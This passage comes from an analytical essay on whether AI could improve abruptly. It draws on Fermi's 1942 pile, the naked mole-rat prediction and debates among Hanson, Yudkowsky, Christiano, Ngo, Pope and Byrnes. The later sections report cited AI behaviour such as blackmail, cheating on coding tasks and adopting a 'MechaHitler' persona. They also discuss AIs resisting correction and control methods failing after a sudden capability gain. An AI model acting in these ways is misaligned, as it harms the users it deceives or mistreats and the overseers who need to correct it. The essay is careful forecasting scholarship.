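When *k* is 1.5, the doublings speed up so much that ability becomes infinite at time 2, so the formula must break down before then. When *k* is 0.5, the mind keeps improving, but each doubling takes about 40 percent longer than the last. Every value of *k* between 0 and 1 gives steady growth that is neither flat nor explosive. The range of curves that allow a smooth takeoff is therefore not narrow in this family, although Yudkowsky had suggested it would be.

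An observer before humans existed could not have estimated *k*, because no animal was redesigning its own brain and natural selection had changed its own workings only a few times in billions of years. Writing the theory as curves makes it possible to say what would refute it, but someone still has to find evidence that distinguishes between the curves.

Hanson's method can produce numerical forecasts because it leaves out what causes each speedup. Yudkowsky objected in June 2008 that it was strange to predict a doubling time of one month whether the next big innovation was a self-improving AI or a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. For the drugs, he could believe something like seven years. Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional, covering whatever innovation came next. Likewise, the method's forecast just before farming would have been a doubling time of 1,500 years,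 whether people were about to plant crops or do something else.

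## Concepts that predicted something not yet seen

None of the concepts tested so far would have let an observer three million years ago predict when the human transition would come or which lineage would bring it about. They may be the wrong concepts, or it may be impossible to check a concept against a new kind of change until the change has happened.

By the summer of 1942, physicists had good evidence that a nuclear chain reaction would work, although nobody had seen one. A weaker example comes from biology, where a theory about insects led to the discovery that naked mole-rats live much like termites.

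### From an idea to a number

In 1933 or 1934 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a self-sustaining reaction, in which breaking up atomic nuclei would release more neutrons than it used, and those neutrons would break up more nuclei. *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (Esposito and Pisanti, 2008) recounts that the idea first involved beryllium, which physicists believed was unstable and gave off neutrons as it disintegrated. That belief soon proved false, and Szilard knew of no element that would sustain the reaction he had described.

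Uranium turned out to be a candidate. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded it with neutrons in Berlin in 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that its nuclei were splitting in two. By the spring of 1939, physicists knew that each split released perhaps two or three new neutrons.

Most of the neutrons released by fission are lost. Slow neutrons readily split only one form of uranium, which makes up 0.7 percent of the natural metal. The rest captures many neutrons without splitting. Szilard and Enrico Fermi therefore planned to embed lumps of uranium in a "pile" of graphite, which slows neutrons down. But graphite also absorbs some neutrons, and others escape through the sides.

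The *multiplication factor*, *k*, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the project, gives the example of 100 neutrons that produce 105 more. Then *k* is 1.05 and the reaction sustains itself. If they produce only 99, *k* is 0.99 and the reaction dies out.

### Piles too small to work

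For most of 1942 there was too little pure uranium and graphite to build a full-sized pile, so Fermi's group built small ones. A small pile can't sustain a chain reaction, because too many neutrons leak out. A pile twice as large in every dimension has eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so it loses a smaller share of its neutrons. Fermi wanted to find out whether a very large pile of the same design would sustain a chain reaction.

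He put a neutron source near the bottom of each small pile and measured how quickly the number of neutrons fell with height. If it fell faster than leakage could explain, the materials were absorbing more neutrons than they produced, and *k* would be below 1 even in a pile of unlimited size. If it fell more slowly, *k* would be above 1 in such a pile.

The results below come from Smyth and from Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, a survey of about 90 early piles.

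| When | Uranium in the pile | *k* for unlimited size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1941 | Commercial oxide in iron cans | 0.87 | Smyth |
| Spring 1942 | Pressed lumps of oxide, heated to drive off moisture | 0.918 | Reed |
| May 1942 | Purer oxide | 0.98 | Smyth |
| July 1942 | Highly purified oxide | 1.007 | Smyth |
| Autumn 1942 | The oxide and metal designs used in the full-sized pile | 1.03 to 1.07 | Smyth |

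The two histories differ on some details. Reed dates the report of the first figure to March 1942 and gives about 1.09 for the best design with metal.

In 1941 nobody could be certain that *k* would ever exceed 1, but the physicists had a good idea of how neutrons were being lost. They attributed losses of a few percent each to the iron cans and the impurities in the oxide, and *k* rose when they removed the cans.

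Arthur Compton, who led the work at Chicago, made two predictions that we can check. In December 1941 he aimed for a chain reaction by 1 October 1942, and his team achieved it two months late. This was partly a plan, since Compton directed the people who would build the pile. His report of 1 July 1942 is a better test. In it he predicted that *k* would reach 1.04 or 1.05 with highly purified oxide and graphite if the builders removed the air. Smyth notes that no measured value had yet passed 1. The best oxide design later reached about 1.04.

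German physicists used the same general theory but got a different answer. In January 1941 Walther Bothe concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons to be useful. Reed describes this as an experimental error, and it led the German program to rely on heavy water, which was hard to obtain. The program had not achieved a chain reaction by the end of the war. A causal model with the right parts can therefore still mislead people if one of its values is wrong.

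### Approaching the threshold

The full-sized pile went up in a squash court at the University of Chicago in November 1942. Its builders could tell when it was about to start because a pile below the threshold already multiplies neutrons. One stray neutron leads to an average of *k* new ones, each of those leads to *k* more, and so on. When *k* is below 1, the total including the first neutron is 1/(1 − *k*), the same formula that gave the expected number of copying attempts up to the first failure.

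Here *k* is the effective value for the actual pile, after leakage.

| Effective *k* | Total neutrons per starting neutron | One divided by the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.9994 | about 1,670 | 0.0006 |

The total rises steeply near the threshold, which makes it hard to extrapolate. The last column is much easier to use because it equals 1 − *k*, which reaches zero at the threshold. Suppose the total is 10 at one stage of construction and 20 after the builders add five more layers. The last column has fallen from 0.1 to 0.05, so if each layer lowers it by the same amount, the reaction should start after another five layers.

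Fermi used a version of this method that allowed for the pile's changing size. According to Smyth, Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the neutron activity at its center and plotted the result against the number of layers. By late November, the line indicated that the reaction would sustain itself at the 56th layer. The builders added a 57th. On 2 December they withdrew the rods that had been absorbing neutrons, and the reaction sustained itself.

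By continuing to measure as they built, the team found the right layer and also corrected an earlier mistake. The pile reached the threshold at only three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required, so the small piles had given values of *k* that were too low. A forecast based only on the small piles would have been right that a chain reaction was possible but wrong about when it would start.

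### What Yudkowsky took from the pile

Yudkowsky told this story the day after he published *Surprised by Brains*, to show that a process that repeats the same step can still change its behavior suddenly. He contrasted the finished pile's effective *k* of 1.0006 with 0.9994. Anyone who had assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56 would have been dangerously wrong.

He also said that the comparison with AI is imperfect because discoveries, unlike neutrons, differ from one another, so there is no obvious unit for counting how many discoveries each one leads to. He thought one could still ask for an AI's "average neutron multiplication factor". A week or so later he wrote that he was using *k* metaphorically, and that human knowledge had fed on itself with a *k* above 1. He also suggested that an AI might cross the threshold just by getting more computers, as a pile can when someone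 adds uranium. In a reply reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson said that growth had opened up new channels for growth before, and that the question was how similar those cases were.

The pile is good evidence that thresholds like this exist. It is less helpful to Yudkowsky as an example of sudden change, because the people watching it had plenty of warning. Even above the threshold, the reaction grew slowly. With *k* at 1.0006, the number of neutrons takes more than 1,100 generations to double. In Fermi's pile this took two minutes, or about a tenth of a second per generation. About 1 percent of the neutrons from splitting uranium emerge after a delay, some up to a minute later. Without this delay, the reaction would have grown far faster above the threshold.

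Fermi could predict the layer at which the pile would become critical because he had measured *k*. Yudkowsky had no comparable measurement for minds, and whether anyone could make one for AI is a separate question.

### A mammal that lives like a termite

Ants, termites and some bees and wasps are *eusocial*, which means they live in colonies where a queen breeds and sterile workers help raise her young. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton offered an explanation based on the unusual genetics of ants, bees and wasps. Males have only one set of chromosomes, so a father passes the same genes to all his daughters. Full sisters therefore share three-quarters of their genes on average, while a mother shares half with her offspring. A worker can pass on more of her genes by raising sisters than by having young of her own.

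Richard Alexander, a zoologist at the University of Michigan, thought this put too much weight on relatedness. In 1974 he argued that eusociality evolves more easily where parents and offspring live close together in a protected nest, because parents can then push their young into becoming workers (Gadagkar, 2021, *More Fun Than Fun: The Unlikely Stardom of the Naked Mole Rat*). Critics replied that birds and mammals also care for their young, so some of them should be eusocial, but biologists knew of none that were.

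Alexander responded by working out what a eusocial vertebrate would be like. Braude (1997), in *The Predictive Power of Evolutionary Biology and the Discovery of Eusociality*, lists twelve features, which Alexander derived roughly as follows:

1. Primitive termites nest inside logs, where they are safe, can enlarge the nest, and have plenty of food that they can reach with little risk. A eusocial vertebrate would need the same.
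2. Few logs are big enough for a colony of vertebrates, so the animal would live entirely underground. That suggested a mammal, and more specifically a rodent.
3. It would eat large roots and tubers, because smaller food is too scattered to support a group.
4. Plants grow large tubers to survive dry seasons, so it would live in tropical regions with wet and dry periods.
5. The soil would be hard clay, which keeps out animals that dig.
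6. Its main predator would be something like a snake, which can enter a burrow but which one or a few defenders can stop. Workers that risked their lives could then save the colony.
7. Taken together, the climate and soil pointed to the open woodland or scrub of Africa.

Alexander described this animal in lectures at seven American universities in 1975 and 1976. At the last lecture on Braude's list, in Flagstaff, Arizona, the mammalogist Terry Vaughan told him that he had given a "perfect description" of the naked mole-rat, a nearly hairless burrowing rodent from East Africa. Vaughan suggested that he contact Jennifer Jarvis. She had studied the mole-rat's ecology and physiology, but nobody yet knew how its colonies were organized.

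Jarvis (1981), in *Eusociality in a Mammal*, described a colony of 40 that she kept in the laboratory, in which only one female bred. The others belonged to two or three castes, which differed in size and in the work they did.

### How good a prediction it was

This result is impressive if Alexander really made the prediction beforehand. The evidence that he did comes mainly from Braude, who wrote about twenty years later to answer creationists' claims that evolutionary theory predicts nothing. Braude cites no written record of the lectures. He was also not a detached observer, since he worked on the same animals and, according to a publication list from Washington University in St. Louis, wrote a 1999 paper with Jarvis. But he names the universities and the man who recognized the animal, so his account is specific enough to check.

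The twelve features are also less impressive than they look, because several follow from others and people who had studied the naked mole-rat already knew where it lived. The one surprising new fact was that it was eusocial. A second species, the Damaraland mole-rat, has a similar social system, which Faulkes treats as convergence. If these were the only two among more than 2,000 rodent species, a random guess would have been right about one time in a thousand. A biologist who guessed only among burrowing African rodents would have had much better odds.

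Braude doesn't say how many other burrowing rodents fit the list but live alone. These would be the control lineages for Alexander's theory, and without them we can't tell how often it gives false positives. If nobody in Alexander's audiences had recognized the animal, he could have said that no such vertebrate had happened to evolve, and we would probably never have heard of the prediction.

Biologists have continued to argue about naked mole-rats. In the title of a 2000 paper on a Reed College reading list, Hynek Burda and colleagues ask whether the animals are eusocial at all. Science News' *First mammal joins the eusocial club* calls it a puzzle that animals as different as mole-rats and termites came to live alike, although Alexander's theory was supposed to explain this. The Salk Institute's *Can naked mole rats peacefully hand over power?* (2026) reports that a new queen can take over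 peacefully, whereas researchers had thought that queens took over by fighting. These disputes are mostly about definitions, causes and details, and they don't undermine Jarvis's observation that one female did all the breeding.

Even at its best, Alexander's prediction was about an animal that already existed, just as astronomers' prediction of Neptune was about an existing planet. He did not forecast that eusociality would evolve in some mammal by a certain date, and his theory gave him no way to do so.

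### What made advance validation possible

Four conditions seem to have mattered, though the mole-rat case did not meet them all.

| Condition | Chain reaction | Naked mole-rat |
|---|---|---|
| Known parts | Neutrons, uranium and graphite | Natural selection, and the habits of termites and rodents |
| A measurable quantity that governs the change | *k* | None |
| Observable cases below the threshold | Piles too small to sustain a reaction | Animals that care for their young but have no workers |
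| A prediction recorded in advance | Compton's reports | Lectures, known mainly from a later account |

Comparing the two cases suggests that knowing the parts helps predict what will appear, while measuring how close the transition is helps predict when. Alexander could work out from known parts what kind of animal to expect, but he had no way to measure how close any species was to becoming eusocial. Fermi had such a measure for his reaction, so he could also predict when it would start.

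Fermi could test each material in his pile separately before he built it. An observer three million years ago, by contrast, would have known only some of the parts of the human transition. The observer would not have known about language, which as far as anyone knows did not exist yet, or how many useful inventions lay ahead.

The average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to would be a closer counterpart to *k* than copying accuracy. Copying accuracy appears in the same formula, but accurate copying can keep a skill alive without improving it. An observer could have measured how well young apes learned to crack nuts, but that would have revealed little about whether their descendants would build on one invention after another. Counting further improvements, however, raises Yudkowsky's problem of finding a common unit.

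Many animals learned from one another without accumulating much, so the observer had plenty of cases below the threshold, but no series of cases that moved steadily toward it. Stone tools stayed simple until 1.8 million years ago, so extrapolating from the record before then would have given no sign of a coming change. Later tools took more procedures to make, but the observer would not have known how many procedures marked the threshold. Fermi knew from arithmetic alone that his threshold was exactly 1. He could also add a layer or change the graphite and see what happened, but the observer had no way to run such experiments.

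Nobody could have recorded a prediction before humans existed, but researchers can still predict undiscovered facts, as Alexander did. For example, someone who thinks that copying accuracy drove the human transition could state what tools from unexcavated sites between 1.8 million and 600,000 years old should look like, and how this differs from what a rival theory implies. Archaeologists could then excavate those sites to test both predictions.

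## How far the human case carries over to AI

Humans and chimpanzees split less than ten million years ago, and their brains still have much the same parts. Yet humans have spread over the planet and built computers, while chimpanzees crack nuts with stones. Many people take this as a sign that AI may also improve abruptly. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans became far more capable than chimpanzees within a few million years, which is very quick compared with earlier changes in animals.
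2. Evolution can make only modest changes to a brain in that time.
3. So a modest change in the design of a mind can greatly increase what it can do.
4. AI developers are also changing the designs of minds.
5. Therefore AI may at some point become far more capable very quickly.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo calls this argument intuitively compelling but then questions it. The last step is the doubtful one, because the human gain may have had causes that are missing from AI development.

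### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano made this objection in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Natural selection made chimpanzees good at surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, which has little to do with inventing technology or building up culture. Simple changes might have made them much better at both, but natural selection doesn't favor a change because it will help distant descendants. Selection also acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even if their group gains a lot.

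Suppose growers breed apples for size for a century and ignore sweetness. If they then start selecting for sweetness, it may rise very fast, because the easy improvements are still available. Size will keep rising slowly. Christiano thinks human abilities rose like sweetness, once conditions began to favor them. Developers are always trying to make AI more useful, so he expects its usefulness to rise more like the apples' size.

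His "smoother" transition would still be fast. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, several times the recent rate.

Christiano also argued that the human case can provide only limited evidence that intelligence naturally arrives in jumps, rather than growing smoothly whenever something selects for it. If his story about selection is true, we would see a large gap between humans and chimpanzees even on the smooth view. So if we had given his story a 25 percent chance before looking at the gap, the gap would have had at least a 25 percent chance on the smooth view. It would have had at most a 100 percent chance on the jump view, so it can favor jumps by at most 4 to 1. If we had given his story only a 5 percent chance, the limit would be 20 to 1.

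In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replied that theories which explain away the few awkward cases often deserve a low prior probability. He also thought Christiano had missed what the human case shows about possible designs for minds. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, and it works on animals already adapted to their way of life. If it could get from something like a chimpanzee to something that builds nuclear plants, there must be small design changes that improve performance at many tasks at once. He argued that this holds whatever evolution was selecting for.

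This reply shows that such designs exist, but not that developers will reach one before they have built many less general systems that are already very useful. Yudkowsky granted that the path should look at least somewhat different when people are deliberately aiming for generality. But he did not think a nearly complete design would have nearly the full effect, since he estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's "technology" and less than 10 percent of its effect on the world.

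### Improvements that developers might miss

Ngo's reply to Christiano depends on whether there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. He gave 50 percent to the first and 30 percent to the second, but admitted that both questions were very hard to make precise.

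Christiano's argument has more than a 15 percent chance of holding up. That figure assumes that he needs both answers to be yes and that the answers are independent, but developers could miss a few simple improvements and still make fairly smooth progress.

One reader of Ngo's post thought the second question was beside the point. The reader took Christiano to be claiming that people aim for usefulness, which culture increases, while evolution selected for short-term reproductive success, which culture did little for. On this reading, Christiano was not claiming that people are better than evolution at finding improvements. The reading is fair, but aiming for usefulness doesn't help much if nobody thinks of the change that would increase it.

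Researchers have overlooked large improvements before. Ngo gives the example of neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized an early type in their book *Perceptrons*, the field dismissed neural networks, which now underlie almost all advanced AI.

Ngo expected Christiano to answer that sudden jumps are rare in other technologies, even though their developers must have overlooked good ideas too. He gave three reasons why AI might be different:

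- **Computing power keeps growing.** If a new idea makes better use of computing power, finding it late means applying it to far more power at once, so the jump is larger. If new ideas and computing power can replace each other, steady growth in computing would instead smooth out the jumps. Ngo guessed that AI had moved from the second situation toward the first.
- **Nobody designs the details.** An engineer knows what each part of a bridge is for. Developers choose a network's general structure and training, and an automatic procedure sets its many internal values. They are therefore more likely to miss what would make it work better.
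- **Developers can't always train for what they want.** They may have to train an AI on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that its skills carry over to others. They would then be selecting for something other than usefulness, much as evolution was selecting for something other than technology.

The third reason is the most damaging to Christiano's argument because it casts doubt on the difference the argument depends on. Even so, Ngo reported that writing the essay had moved him only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff.

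### Ngo's explanation of the gap

A year later, Ngo was arguing the other side with Yudkowsky. In a September 2021 document that the two discussed in written comments, Ngo suggested that humans differ from chimpanzees in three main ways. We have bigger brains, we have a range of small adaptations that make us better at learning from others (such as an infant's attention to speech and urge to mimic), and we grow up surrounded by culture.

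None of these requires a new kind of thinking, and Ngo doubted that evolution had time to produce one. He thought chimpanzees already have fairly general intelligence but do not direct it at the skills an economy rewards. Evolution did not select for those skills because there was no culture worth learning from, and culture accumulated slowly because it depends heavily on accurate copying. An AI learns from human language from the start, so it should not get the same sudden boost from culture later.

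Ngo predicted from this account that chimpanzees with our adaptations for learning and cooperation, raised in a culture as rich as ours, could do many manual jobs and perhaps operate machinery. He cited Washoe, a chimpanzee raised in a human family, as moderately impressive evidence, but warned that reports of such animals are probably biased toward success. Nobody can fully test this prediction, because no chimpanzee has these adaptations.

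He also predicted that an AI trained only to answer questions would find it hard to act in the world, for much the same reason chimpanzees would find science hard. Beth Barnes, another AI researcher, was not convinced, because she thought predicting the world and influencing it might have much more in common than living among chimpanzees and doing science.

Barnes also offered a different explanation of the gap. Humans might be the least intelligent species whose cleverest members can keep culture accumulating. Culture then let the population grow, and the most able person in a larger population tends to be further above average. If ability follows a bell curve, the top person in ten thousand is about 3.7 standard deviations above average, while the top person in a billion is about 6. Ngo replied that members of one species interbreed, which limits how much they can differ. Barnes thought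 chance differences in development could still be large.

Carl Shulman accepted that culture depends on accurate copying but pointed out that other things depend on accuracy in the same way. For example, if one mistake ruins a 200-step engineering project, improving accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent per step raises the chance of success from 13 to 82 percent. AI might therefore become abruptly more useful as its reasoning gets more reliable, even though it has had access to culture all along.

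In a follow-up conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether culture was a special case. Yudkowsky thought complicated histories usually contain thresholds, and that the history of AI looks smooth only because we don't know it yet. Ngo answered that people will do whatever AI can't, which should soften any threshold. Early humans had no such help, and he argued that they would have developed more gradually if another intelligent species had taught them its culture.

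Ngo's account is a good reason not to expect AI to repeat the particular jump that humans made, but Shulman's example shows why the account can't rule out other jumps.

### What a generation passes on

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope made a similar argument by comparing how fast brains and genes change. He supposed that a brain changes what it has learned twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the genes once. He argued that in most animals what the brain has learned is lost at death, but that once humans could pass on even one part in 10,000 of it, culture could advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

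Pope saw no comparable waste in AI development that a new method could remove. Developers put most of their computing power into the learning itself, rather than running a billion steps of learning, deleting the result and then making one small adjustment to the design. Each new model also learns from what people have already written down.

The figure of 100,000 depends on the assumption that a change in a brain is worth at least as much as a step of evolution. Early stone tools changed slowly, which shows that culture did not at first advance at anything like that rate.

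A more serious problem is that other animals also pass on what they learn. Chimpanzees and bumblebees that fail to invent a skill can learn it from a trained companion, yet neither has built a civilization. Passing on some knowledge is therefore not enough to explain what happened to humans.

Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, offered a fuller explanation in *Sharp left turn discourse, an opinionated review* (2025). A "sharp left turn" is a sudden gain in an AI's general ability, after which existing methods of controlling it may stop working. Byrnes argued that open-ended progress has three ingredients: producing and passing on ideas, selecting the good ones, and building further ideas on those. He thought Pope had explained only the first.

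Byrnes asked readers to imagine mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody has given them anything new to read, because they can tell which ideas make sense, discard the rest and keep going. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, could do something similar because the rules determined who had won, but most subjects have no rules that settle which ideas are right.

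According to Byrnes, the AI models available to the public in early 2025 did not select and accumulate ideas in this way to any significant degree. A person who spots a mistaken belief can drop it for good, but when a model corrected itself, the correction lasted only for that conversation unless developers retrained it. If he is right, AI has inherited human culture but not yet the ability that built it. Acquiring that ability could produce a jump even though Pope's original source of gain is already used up.

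Pope still thought a fast takeoff could happen if AIs did AI research or kept improving their own training data. He wanted forecasters to study those two processes directly instead of reasoning from human evolution.

### How the claims about AI have held up

Some of these arguments rest on facts about AI that have changed. In 2021 Ngo doubted Yudkowsky's suggestion that AI would improve by running more computation, because it was then hard for a trained network to use more. By the time Byrnes wrote, OpenAI's o1 and similar models worked through long chains of reasoning before answering, so extra computation did help. But a commenter on Byrnes's review cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that steady progress this way requires exponentially more computation.

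Byrnes's account of o1 also supports Ngo's worry about training on whatever is easy to measure. As far as Byrnes could tell, developers had trained o1 on problems with known answers and hoped its reasoning would carry over. It did carry over to new problems in science and mathematics, but he had heard such models got slightly worse at poetry.

Pope and Ngo were right that models start from human culture. But this premise describes a smaller part of training than it did in 2021, because models now learn more from their own attempts at problems, not only from what people wrote.

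Christiano's expectation of smooth progress is harder to check. The commenter who cited Ord expected AI to keep improving fairly smoothly because extra computation brings small gains. Byrnes replied that he meant a different kind of improvement, which had not yet begun, in which an AI keeps learning on its own without people supplying new data or designs. He guessed that the change would take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. If he is right, steady progress before the change is weak evidence about how abrupt it will be.

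In 2021 Ngo predicted that AI could do mathematics by relatively shallow methods, the same way it had learned to play Go. Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was probably shallower than science but noted that AI had mastered Go but not yet mathematics. By the time Byrnes wrote, developers were building programs such as AlphaProof that search for mathematical proofs. Software such as Lean can check whether a proof is correct, and the AI can learn from the result.

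These programs do little to settle the argument between Ngo and Yudkowsky, since neither expected mathematics to be the last field AI would master. They are also compatible with Byrnes's view, because Lean can check whether a proof is correct, just as the rules of chess determine who has won. Research in fields without such a check, such as moral philosophy or economics, would be a better test of his view.

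### Evidence about AI and evidence about forecasters

All these objections concern the use of the human case as evidence about how AI will develop, which requires the two changes to have similar causes. But the human case can also be evidence about how reliable forecasters' concepts are. That use only requires forecasters to reason about the two changes in similar ways.

People check a kitchen thermometer in boiling water before using it on a roast, even though meat and water behave differently. If it reads 80 degrees Celsius when it should read 100, the thermometer is inaccurate, and the differences between meat and water don't change that.

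If Pope is right that AI cannot gain from culture as humans did, the gap between humans and chimpanzees gives us no reason to expect a jump in AI. But that doesn't make it any more reliable to forecast AI by extending the trend in its test scores. The same method, applied to hominin brains three million years ago, would have missed most of their later growth, because a trend can't reveal a feedback process that has not started yet. Pope's argument would rule out one such process for AI, but he names two others that could break the trend.

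Pope therefore went too far when he concluded that AI forecasters should not refer to evolution for any purpose. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objected that ignoring every past case whose mechanism is understood and does not apply directly to AI would mean throwing out most arguments from past cases. A past case can still be used to test a concept when its mechanism differs from AI's. Ngo's question about whether anyone could have foreseen the gains from culture is such a test, although he raised it in an essay about how AI will develop.

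The same test can be applied to Christiano's own rule, which implies that progress is smooth in whatever a process selects for and may be abrupt in anything else. An observer who held this rule three million years ago would have allowed for a sudden rise in toolmaking, but equally for one in digging or singing, so the rule gives no probability for the rise that happened. Christiano also knew about humans when he proposed the rule, so its fit to the human case is accommodation rather than prediction. Both problems weaken the rule as a forecasting tool, even if he is right that developers select for usefulness and evolution did not.

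Yudkowsky's dialogue is a poor test of concepts because its imagined observers borrowed ideas from human science. That flaw does not affect the separate evidence about whether a small change to an ape's brain produced a large gain in ability.

Some objections weaken both the analogy between humans and AI and the use of the human case to test concepts. If an extraordinary accident produced humans, a forecaster who gave their arrival a low probability made no mistake, and AI developers may not be able to count on similar luck. An objection to the analogy can also weaken a test of concepts if it explains why a concept failed and shows that the cause is now absent. For instance, someone could argue that the observer had only skulls and stones to measure, while developers can test a model on thousands of tasks. This would be a good defense of extrapolating AI trends if those tasks include the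 abilities that matter most. Even perfectly accurate measurements of skulls and stones would not have shown the observer how well hominins learned from one another.

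## What can be checked before advanced AI exists

We can test a concept against the arrival of humans only in hindsight. But AI is still developing, so a forecaster can write down what a concept implies for the next year and check it a year later. This works only if the concept implies something about the next year, and Yudkowsky's critics say his account of AI does not.

### Whether the case for disaster makes predictions

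In September 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can't tell from an AI's training what it will want once it is far more powerful, and that most things it might want would lead it to kill everyone as a side effect. They compare training with natural selection, whose results, such as the human taste for ice cream, would have been hard to predict.

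Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the website of their company, Mechanize. They argued that nobody can now test a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligent AIs, though they said it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They also complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had foreseen neither language models nor how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and had then claimed that their theory was compatible with both.

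As evidence from existing models, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of behavior that they say we should expect if AIs have alien drives, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and a chatbot calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and admire Hitler, so the list fits human drives better. A critic who signs as S.K. replies that almost no ordinary person would start playing MechaHitler because of a badly worded instruction, and that one model's obsession with spirals looks alien by any standard. This evidence can't settle much without a list, written beforehand, of which behaviors would count as alien.

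Barnett and colleagues add that the theory "would most naturally predict" AIs plotting to kill everyone, but the millions of people who use AIs every day rarely, if ever, catch one doing so. This seems inconsistent with their main complaint, since a theory that has made a false prediction is testable. S.K. argues that the theory does not predict such plots yet, because no current model could survive without people or take over the world, so it would gain nothing by trying.

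Suppose S.K. is roughly right. The chance of catching no such plot by now might have been 90 percent if the pessimists are correct about superintelligence and 99 percent if they are wrong. Catching none then favors the optimists by only 1.1 to 1, so someone who gave the pessimists a 50 percent chance of being correct should lower it to about 48 percent.

A claim about an unprecedented event can be true even if few early tests of it are possible. The lack of tests is therefore not a reason to dismiss the claim, though it doesn't support it either. Anyone nearly certain of disaster from advanced AI must rely on the argument alone, and few arguments with so many unchecked steps can justify near certainty.

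Optimists such as Barnett and colleagues have a similar problem. They expect developers to make AI safe by fixing faults as they appear, as developers did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Those models were too weak to resist correction, so their record is limited evidence about models that can resist it. Barnett and colleagues reply that AIs will pass through many stages in which they can resist in some circumstances but not others. People will be able to check this prediction as AIs get stronger.

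In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) reviewed the book and made a different objection, that its argument proves too much because it also applies to our descendants. They too will change through selection and training and become more powerful than we are. If we can't predict what they will want, the same reasoning implies that they will kill anyone weaker. In effect, Hanson checked the argument by using our descendants as a comparison case. Some people he talked to replied that AI might change faster than our descendants, or that human desires are harder to reshape. He doubted that either difference was large enough to matter.

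Two readers of the review suggested how to test part of the theory today. Falk Lieder argued that a taste for ice cream was predictable, because animals evolve simple detectors for things that helped their ancestors, such as sugar, and a new food can trigger the same detector. Erich Grunewald answered that this might explain ice cream but hardly poetry, chess or monasteries. Lieder's idea was also easy to fit to ice cream after the fact. But Lieder thought it should predict how particular AI systems will go wrong outside their training, and researchers could record such predictions before testing a new model.

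### Scoring the debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky made many incidental predictions in their debate, and some can now be checked. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored these in 2023. To avoid picking especially good or bad predictions, the author considered only questions from the book of the debate on which strong evidence had arrived. For each question, the author judged who would have been more surprised by the outcome, someone who had believed Hanson or someone who had believed Yudkowsky.

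| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before emulations of human brains? | Yes | Slightly more likely not | Yudkowsky |
| Can AIs easily exchange what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one AI help other projects? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
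| Do better algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |

The author left two further questions open because the predictions were too unclear: whether AI would need the knowledge humans have accumulated, and whether progress would come from a few big insights or many small ones. Overall, the author thought Hanson had done a little better and that his policy of relying on tested concepts had held up well.

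Three to two is the closest result that five questions allow. The two questions about sharing are nearly the same, as the author acknowledged, and counting them as one makes the score two to two. Hanson's successful predictions still give his policy some support, because he based them on what economists know about how technologies become standardized and spread. His view of Cyc had no such basis in growth economics.

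Readers disputed the verdict on exchanging knowledge. One would have decided it for Yudkowsky, because developers mostly train each new model from scratch. Averaging the internal values of two language models can combine what they know, but only if the models share their starting values and early training. Others pointed out that developers can also train one model to imitate another, or connect two models so that one uses the other's internal signals. Hanson and Yudkowsky had not said what would count as exchanging knowledge "easily".

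They had not defined computing power precisely enough either. A commenter estimated that between 2012 and 2020 better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 44, while the computation used in the largest training runs rose more than 10,000-fold. This favors Hanson only if computing power includes the increase developers got by spending more money, because chips became cheaper by less than a factor of 44. Another reader objected that the factor of 44 came from one narrow measure and did not represent a general gain in efficiency.

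Later evidence suggests the question was badly posed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. But it also cites research showing that many algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale. If so, someone with excellent algorithms and little hardware would gain much less than Yudkowsky expected, and someone who bought hardware without improving the algorithms would waste much of it.

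A more basic limitation of the scoring is that neither man attached probabilities to most of these predictions, so the author had to guess how surprised each would have been. A forecaster who gave an outcome 80 percent should be much less surprised by it than one who gave it 30 percent, but "promising" and "unlikely" could mean either figure. The five questions also don't directly test whether runaway self-improvement by an AI is possible, which was the main subject of the debate.

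### A scenario graded early

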